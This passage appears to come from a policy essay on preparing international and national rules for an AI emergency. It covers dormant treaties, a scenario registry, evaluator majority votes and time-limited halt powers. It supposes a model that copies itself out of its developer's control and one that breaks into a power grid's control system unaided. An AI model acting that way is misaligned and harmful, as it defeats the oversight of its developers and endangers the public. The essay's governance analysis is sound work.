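Wilkinson and colleagues make a detailed case for preparing agreements before an AI crisis. They think that binding international rules are nearly impossible today, because the United States and China each put national advantage first, but that a serious crisis could briefly make them possible. Their study therefore mainly concerns the rules governments adopt after a crisis. It covers the first week of a crisis in less detail, though many of the preparations would help with both.

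The study compares the 2008 financial crisis, the COVID-19 pandemic and WannaCry, ransomware that encrypted files and demanded payment to unlock them. In May 2017, WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It hit over a third of the trusts in Britain's National Health Service and cost the service £92 million. Some trusts shut down their systems as a precaution because central advice had not reached them in time.

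That evening a security researcher, Marcus Hutchins, noticed that the software kept trying to contact a web address that nobody owned. He bought the address to track the infections and found that copies of WannaCry stopped spreading once they got an answer from it. It took only one person to stop the outbreak and one company, Microsoft, to write a patch for the underlying flaw. But Microsoft had released the patch two months earlier, and thousands of organizations had not installed it. An authority able to make hospitals update their computers in April would have helped more than one that took charge in May.

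Wilkinson's team counts the British response as a success, partly because the new National Cyber Security Centre had enough technical credibility to coordinate it through informal contacts. That judgment seems generous, given that the attackers had left an off switch in their software. The study is more persuasive about what followed. Britain centralized its response to cyber emergencies, but very little changed internationally because no institution had jurisdiction or a prepared procedure.

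Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that the response to the 2008 crisis worked because it met four conditions at once. The Monday case only partly meets them.

| Condition | 2008 | The Monday case |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric harm | All major economies had failing banks | Every country's grid is at risk, but whoever holds the model also has a weapon |
| Existing institutions | Central banks, finance ministries and the G20 | Safety institutes without an emergency mandate |
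| Epistemic clarity (agreement about what is happening) | Officials understood how financial panic spreads | Clear to anyone who can repeat the test |
| Concentrated authority | Central banks could act without new laws | The developer controls its own model, but nobody controls all the developers |

Only one of the three cases met all four conditions, so the study can't show which condition mattered most or whether three would be enough. The 2008 crisis also fits the conditions less neatly than the table suggests. The heads of the British and American central banks disagreed at first about what kind of crisis it was, and the harm was not symmetric, since Iceland was hit harder than most countries. Still, the conditions help to explain why a frightening AI incident might produce no agreement. If one country's model attacked another country's grid, the two governments would probably spend the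 following weeks arguing over who was to blame.

### Agreements that wait for a trigger

The study's main proposal is the dormant treaty, which governments draft in calm times and adopt when a crisis makes that politically possible. Chatham House suggests that governments fix the scope and main obligations beforehand, write the rest in modules they can match to the crisis, and rely on existing enforcement bodies. Its example is an amendment to cut hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases. The draft was ready years before governments agreed to it in Kigali in 2016.

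Nuclear safety offers a closer parallel. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents in only five months, because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published voluntary guidelines on the subject the year before. That is fast for a treaty, but too slow when governments must respond within days. A draft helps them prepare sooner for the next accident, but they need an agreement already in force to respond to the current one.

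Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, in force since 1949, is an if-then commitment of this kind between governments. If someone attacks one ally, each of the others must help with whatever action it thinks necessary. The allies invoked it on 12 September 2001, one day after the attacks on the United States, on condition that the attack had come from abroad. They confirmed this 20 days later, on 2 October, after American officials had shown them the evidence. The allies were already on friendly terms, and each was free to decide how much to do.

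An advance agreement on AI might take effect when two safety institutes confirm that a model can break into a power grid's control system unaided. Each government would then order its developers to run the same test on their own models within 24 hours. Any developer whose model also succeeds would halt training of that model and its successors for 14 days. The governments could use those two weeks to negotiate whatever the agreement doesn't cover.

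Such a promise can't be kept if the official who has to give the order lacks the legal power. Chatham House therefore recommends that each country delegate authority in advance. Defined conditions would automatically activate powers to demand data, impose temporary operating restrictions and open the international channels, subject to limits that courts can enforce. In the United States, halting training or internal use would require a new law. The law should probably also name the responsible official, because an automatic trigger doesn't save much time if three departments claim the right to decide whether its conditions have been met.

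### Exchanging plans before the emergency

Mengesha has a more modest proposal, which is that institutions show one another what they intend to do. It would work through a Scenario Response Registry:

1. An independent panel with rotating members writes a library of scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of its developer's control.
2. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies each file a plan for every relevant scenario. The plan gives the threshold for acting, the action itself and the resources set aside for it.
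3. A public authority compares the plans, looks for gaps and clashes, and suggests changes.
4. Exercises and real incidents lead the panel to revise the scenarios.

Advance plans might have exposed the problems in the invented timeline for the Monday case. The second developer would have stated in its plan, months beforehand, that it would postpone release but continue training. Beijing might have stated in its own plan that it would need test logs before asking Chinese laboratories to stop. Someone comparing the two plans could have seen that the response would fail, and officials would have had months to fix it.

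Part of the argument rests on experiments in which players must jointly contribute enough money to avoid a disaster. When the players don't know how much is enough, contributions collapse, even among people who want to cooperate. Mengesha infers that people hold back because they doubt that others will act. A registry would reduce that doubt but not the uncertainty tested in the experiments, which was about where the danger begins.

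Companies have reasons not to take part, since a precise plan limits what managers can do later and ambiguity helps them bargain with regulators. Everyone also benefits from preparation, but the losses fall on whoever has to slow down. To offset this, the proposal includes incentives, including easier access to government contracts and public computing power for firms with good plans. A firm might also post a bond that it would lose if it failed to act on its own trigger. The bond would need to be large, because a developer that expects to gain $500 million by continuing will readily forfeit $50 million.

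Mengesha thinks transparency may improve coordination considerably even without legal commitments. This is plausible for misunderstandings, such as two agencies each expecting the other to call the grid operators, but less so for the second developer, whose managers understood the situation and preferred to keep training. The registry would at least make their choice visible in advance, so a legislature could decide whether to forbid it.

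### A rapid-response group of safety institutes

WHO and cybersecurity agencies send experts across borders during an emergency, and several writers want something similar for AI. Chatham House would start with teams from allied countries' safety institutes, which would diagnose the threat and help contain it. It considers the Network the most likely host for these teams.

Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* proposes a standing Rapid Response Network that includes China, with binding commitments to share data within 24 to 48 hours whenever harm from AI crosses a border. Separate notification agreements between governments would oblige each regulator to respond as far as its own law allows. The article argues that such agreements need no new treaty body and could be working within months.

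Its evidence is the response to Grok's sexualized images. Malaysia and Indonesia banned the chatbot, British and French authorities investigated, and California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop. The company then blocked the images only in places where they were illegal. The response was fragmented, but faster data sharing would have changed little because every regulator already knew about the images from the news. The governments also had different laws, which a notification agreement would not change.

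The trigger would have to change to cover Monday's problem, because the break-in harmed nobody and crossed no border. Membership is also a problem because neither China nor India belongs to the Network. A group limited to allies could begin sooner and share more, but it would leave out the Chinese laboratory that was a month behind. Governments could start with the allies and give China a narrower link for test results and warnings, which is roughly what the planned US-China channel could become.

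### Which governments have plans or have practiced

The broadest survey comes from *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November by the World Internet Conference, an international organization based in Beijing. Researchers in Beijing and at Cambridge led the program, which examined 24 countries' public records up to 31 August.

| Arrangement judged relatively stable | Countries out of 24 |
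|---|---|
| Monitoring for signs of risk | 16 |
| Emergency coordination, recovery and review | About 40 percent |
| Cross-border notification and joint exercises | 7 |
| Sharing reports of incidents and near misses | 6 |

These governments are much better prepared to notice a danger than to tell anyone abroad about it. The figures could be too low, because the assessors could not count secret plans, or too high, because a published arrangement may not work in practice. The World Internet Conference also recommends specialist contact points, criteria for escalation, response deadlines and joint exercises. Its largely Chinese writing group and a British think tank have arrived at nearly the same list, which is mildly encouraging for anyone hoping to negotiate one.

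China has gone furthest in bringing AI into its general emergency system. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside natural disasters. A September 2025 guide from China's cybersecurity standards committee addresses government departments as well as companies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security*. But *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic Risk*, a conference version of the first paper, says that concrete mechanisms for prevention and warning were still under development.

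Britain's National Risk Register treats AI as a chronic risk, meaning a medium- or long-term challenge. In February 2026, a minister told Parliament that a separate departmental register does include loss of control over an AI system, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wants ministers to have emergency powers to demand information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to models, according to Burges Salmon's *Preparing for AI emergencies*.

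The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has run AI incident exercises with companies. On 13 June 2024, more than 50 experts worked through a simulated attack on an AI system. Akin Gump's *CISA, JCDC, Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise* calls this the first federal exercise of its kind with the private sector. At a later session, companies tested a draft playbook for sharing information, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise*. Both exercises concerned security incidents, so neither rehearsed a decision to halt a model because of its capabilities.

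RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes harder scenarios, in which the government had publicly backed and funded the company whose model caused the crisis. Players found that acting against the company meant admitting their own failure. They also argued about when a wave of cyberattacks becomes a national crisis, and they had to rely on the developer's account of the risks.

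RAND, an American research organization, also ran seven two-hour games between June 2025 and April 2026 in which China exploited American anger about AI. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that players could not establish who was responsible quickly enough to respond, and that the United States and its allies lacked ways to act together. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* quotes a participant in another simulation who complained that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of the contingencies. These are the impressions of small groups in invented situations, but the players met many of the obstacles that officials would meet if a crisis came soon, even though the players had set aside time for the problem in advance.

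*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that AI companies were also preparing for the aftermath of a disaster. According to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, the scenarios include failures of banks, telecommunications, power and water, and one concern is how to educate Congress afterwards. OpenAI confirmed that it holds preparedness exercises and said it does not regard the scenarios as inevitable. If each company rehearses privately, it may learn to protect itself without finding out what its competitors would do.

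### What a central authority can do

11 September 2001 was Ben Sliney's first day as national operations manager at the US Federal Aviation Administration. Fifty-six minutes after the first plane hit the World Trade Center, he ordered every aircraft over the United States to land. The order wasn't part of any existing plan, and he gave it without waiting for permission. About 4,500 aircraft landed safely. An agreement among airlines could not have worked as well, because if even one airline had kept flying, controllers could not have told its planes from hijacked ones.

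This is the best case for a central authority. Sliney's agency could see every plane, and every pilot was used to obeying it, so it didn't have to persuade anyone. A similar official with power over American AI developers could have stopped the second developer's training at hour 42 of the invented timeline. That order would also have given Washington something to offer Beijing.

However, Sliney had authority only over American airspace. Planes crossing the Atlantic needed somewhere else to land, and Canada took in more than 200 of them. Canada was a friendly neighbor with no reason to want the planes to stay in the air, but a government whose AI laboratory is a month behind has a good reason to let it keep training.

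### Wrong halts and missed warnings

An order to land planes is also easy to reverse. Governments find it harder to abandon a policy they have publicly defended, even when the alarm was false. In 1976, after an outbreak of swine flu among soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole American population. More than 40 million people received the vaccine, but the pandemic never came. Officials suspended the program in December after some recipients developed a rare paralyzing illness. Most other countries had watched and waited, so the mistake affected relatively few people outside the United States. If a world authority had made the same decision, it would have applied to every country.

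A needless halt to training does less harm than that, because training can resume. But a halt to release or internal use can take a model away from defenders. Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of software flaws that attackers might otherwise have found first. If a world authority had banned its use in April as too dangerous, banks and software makers would have lost that head start.

A central authority can also miss a danger or hide one. The Soviet government did not announce the Chernobyl accident for two days. On 28 April 1986, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden set off radiation alarms on their way into the building, and Swedish officials worked out that the source was abroad. The Soviet government admitted the accident that evening. Sweden had its own detectors and did not answer to the Soviet government. If a single world authority had run every monitoring station,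 its officials would have had the same reasons to keep quiet, and nobody outside could have contradicted them.

A national authority could also have a conflict of interest, as the players in Europe discovered when their own government had paid for the dangerous model. An American president who had promised to win the AI race might not want the leading company to stop. If a single office has the sole power to confirm that the result is real, he needs to pressure only that office.

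### Five evaluators and a vote

A country or a group of countries could reduce these errors by asking several evaluators and acting on the majority. Suppose five evaluators test each model. Each one catches 90 percent of real dangers and raises a false alarm about 5 percent of harmless models, and they err independently. The probability that at least three catch a real danger is

10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.991.

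The same formula with 0.05 and 0.95 gives a false-alarm rate of about 0.0012.

| Rule for raising the alarm | Real dangers caught | Harmless models halted |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator decides | 90% | 5% |
| Any one of five | 99.999% | 22.6% |
| Any two of five | 99.95% | 2.3% |
| Three of five | 99.1% | 0.12% |
| All five | 59% | Almost none |

A majority vote helps even more when dangerous models are rare. If one model in a hundred is dangerous, only about 15 percent of a single evaluator's alarms are correct, compared with about 90 percent of the alarms a majority supports. A majority is also harder to corrupt, because an official who wanted to halt a rival's model on a pretext would have to win over three evaluators.

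These gains depend heavily on the evaluators' independence. Suppose 5 percent of dangers lie in a blind spot that all five evaluators share because they use the same tests. Each evaluator still catches 90 percent overall, so the problem wouldn't be visible in any one evaluator's record. But the majority now catches only 94.9 percent of dangers and misses about six times as many as before. Adding evaluators who use the same tests can't raise the catch rate above 95 percent. Shared flaws also increase false alarms. If half of each evaluator's false alarms come from a flaw in the common test, the majority wrongly halts 2.5 percent of harmless models, roughly twenty times the original figure.

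Congolese laboratories missed Ebola this spring because they were using tests for a different virus. AI evaluators should probably share a test so that they can compare results, but also be required to keep some tests of their own in case the shared one misses something.

A majority vote among evaluators may take less time than people expect. If five evaluators start together and each needs between one and five days, with every length equally likely, the third verdict arrives after three days on average, the same as for a single evaluator. The first verdict would arrive after about 1.7 days, so waiting for a majority adds a little over a day compared with acting on the first alarm. Giving five organizations access to a dangerous model within days, without letting anybody steal it, is harder than collecting their votes.

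### Powers that outlast the emergency

A central authority that makes its first halt correctly would then have offices, staff and a success to point to, and its leaders may see new dangers everywhere. *Autocratization by Decree* (Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney, 2021), which used data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016, found that a democracy was 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency, when leaders hold exceptional powers, than without one. If the usual risk in a given year were 4 percent, it would be 7 percent under an emergency.

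Emergency declarations may not cause all of this difference. A war or an uprising can both weaken a democracy and lead to a declaration, and some leaders who declare emergencies were already planning to take more power. Even so, such leaders find emergency powers useful, which is itself a warning. But an official who can switch off data centers has much less control over people's lives than one who can ban meetings and censor newspapers.

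Even in stable democracies, emergency powers often last longer than intended. President Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and his successors were still renewing it more than 45 years later. A 1976 law let both houses of Congress end an emergency by simple majority. After a 1983 Supreme Court ruling against such votes, the president could veto a decision to end an emergency, and Donald Trump vetoed one such decision in 2019. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015 and extended it six times. By the time it ended two years later, parliament had written versions of several of the powers into ordinary law.

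American governors may already have more power over AI than they realize. *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that many state laws define a disaster broadly enough to include "man-made" events. Many of these laws let a governor who declares a disaster suspend regulations and commandeer private property. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Michigan's supreme court struck down a law that had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely, and Pennsylvania's voters limited declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extended them. Both changes came after governors had used the powers and opinion had divided along party lines.

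The Cato Institute wants objective, independently checked findings before any governor may act, and says a laboratory's internal warning should not be enough. In the invented timeline, the American safety institute repeated the break-in by Wednesday morning, so this rule would have delayed a state order by about a day and a half. The delay does no harm if the developer has already halted internal use, as it had there. If the developer refused to stop, or refused to let anyone repeat the test, the delay could be the most dangerous part of the week.

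### One catastrophe against many abuses

Supporters of a central authority can reply that these harms are small compared with the danger. A mistaken halt wastes money, and voters can remove officials who abuse their powers at the next election, but nobody can undo the deaths if a model helps someone kill a tenth of humanity. On this view, failing to prevent one such catastrophe would be worse than any number of ordinary abuses.

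In the evaluator example, lowering the threshold for a halt from three of the five evaluators to any two catches slightly more dangerous models and halts many more harmless ones. If one model in a hundred is dangerous, the change is worthwhile when missing a dangerous model does more harm than about 260 needless halts, as it obviously would in a real catastrophe. This reply is therefore a good argument for acting on weaker evidence. But it doesn't show that the evaluators need to be under one command, because five independent evaluators can adopt a more sensitive rule as easily as a central authority can.

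It also assumes that the abuses are temporary. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that past totalitarian governments fell partly because new leaders lost faith in the system and people could see that life was better abroad. Under a totalitarian world government, people would have no foreign country to compare with their own. Advanced AI could make such a government even more durable if machines did the watching and policing that now require the cooperation of many people. In that case the tyranny would be irreversible, and the comparison should count it as the same kind of harm as the catastrophe.

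The comparison then depends on probabilities. Suppose a world authority would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe this century from 3 percent to 1 percent, and permanent tyranny would be half as bad as the catastrophe. The authority is worth creating only if it adds less than 4 percentage points to the chance of permanent tyranny. Nobody can estimate the authority's effect on either risk well enough to settle the matter, but the calculation gives a reason to look for arrangements that keep most of the protection with less risk of tyranny. That risk depends a good deal on how much power the authority has and how long it lasts.

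### Narrow powers with expiry dates

Some countries already try to do this in their constitutions. In South Africa, a state of emergency lapses after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. The first extension needs a simple majority, and every later one needs 60 percent of the members. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed steeper thresholds in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), with successive renewals needing 60, 70 and then 80 percent. The government would then have to convince more of its opponents each time. Under the American law of 1976, by contrast, the president's opponents need a large majority to end an emergency.

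A national law on AI halts could combine these rules with the five evaluators.

| Element | Possible rule | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Five evaluators under different superiors, each with some tests of its own | More places from which someone could steal the model |
| Starting a halt | Any two confirm the danger, and one named official gives the order | Halts about 2 percent of harmless models |
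| Scope | Training and internal use of the dangerous model and its successors; older models keep running | Officials must quickly decide what counts as a successor |
| Length | 72 hours, extended to 30 days if three evaluators agree | The danger may last longer |
| Renewal | The legislature, by growing majorities | A minority could end a necessary halt |
| Afterwards | Published reasons, and compensation if the alarm was false | Officials may hesitate because of the cost |

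In this design, a central authority orders halts and independent bodies do the testing. It uses the more sensitive two-evaluator rule for a short halt, which is easy to reverse, and the stricter majority rule for a long one. Under the earlier assumption about test times, the second verdict on a real danger would arrive after about 2.3 days, or Wednesday night on Monday's schedule. Officials could order the second developer to halt training on Thursday morning.

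Expiry dates suit emergencies that end, such as floods. A dangerous ability doesn't disappear after 30 days, and the same method will produce it again when training resumes. If the evaluators and developers haven't found a safeguard by then, the legislature has to either renew the halt or pass a permanent rule, such as a license for models above a certain level of ability. Temporary powers can also become permanent this way, as they did in France. But a legislature at least debates such a law in public, and it can grant a narrower power than the one expiring.

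For such laws to cover more than one country, governments would have to link them through an if-then commitment. Each government would order its own developers to stop when evaluators on both sides had confirmed the danger, and each order would lapse if the other government did not issue its own within 48 hours. No official would have power over the whole world, and neither side would have to halt alone for long. But each government would have to accept at least one evaluator it does not control, and would still have to check whether the other side's machines had stopped.
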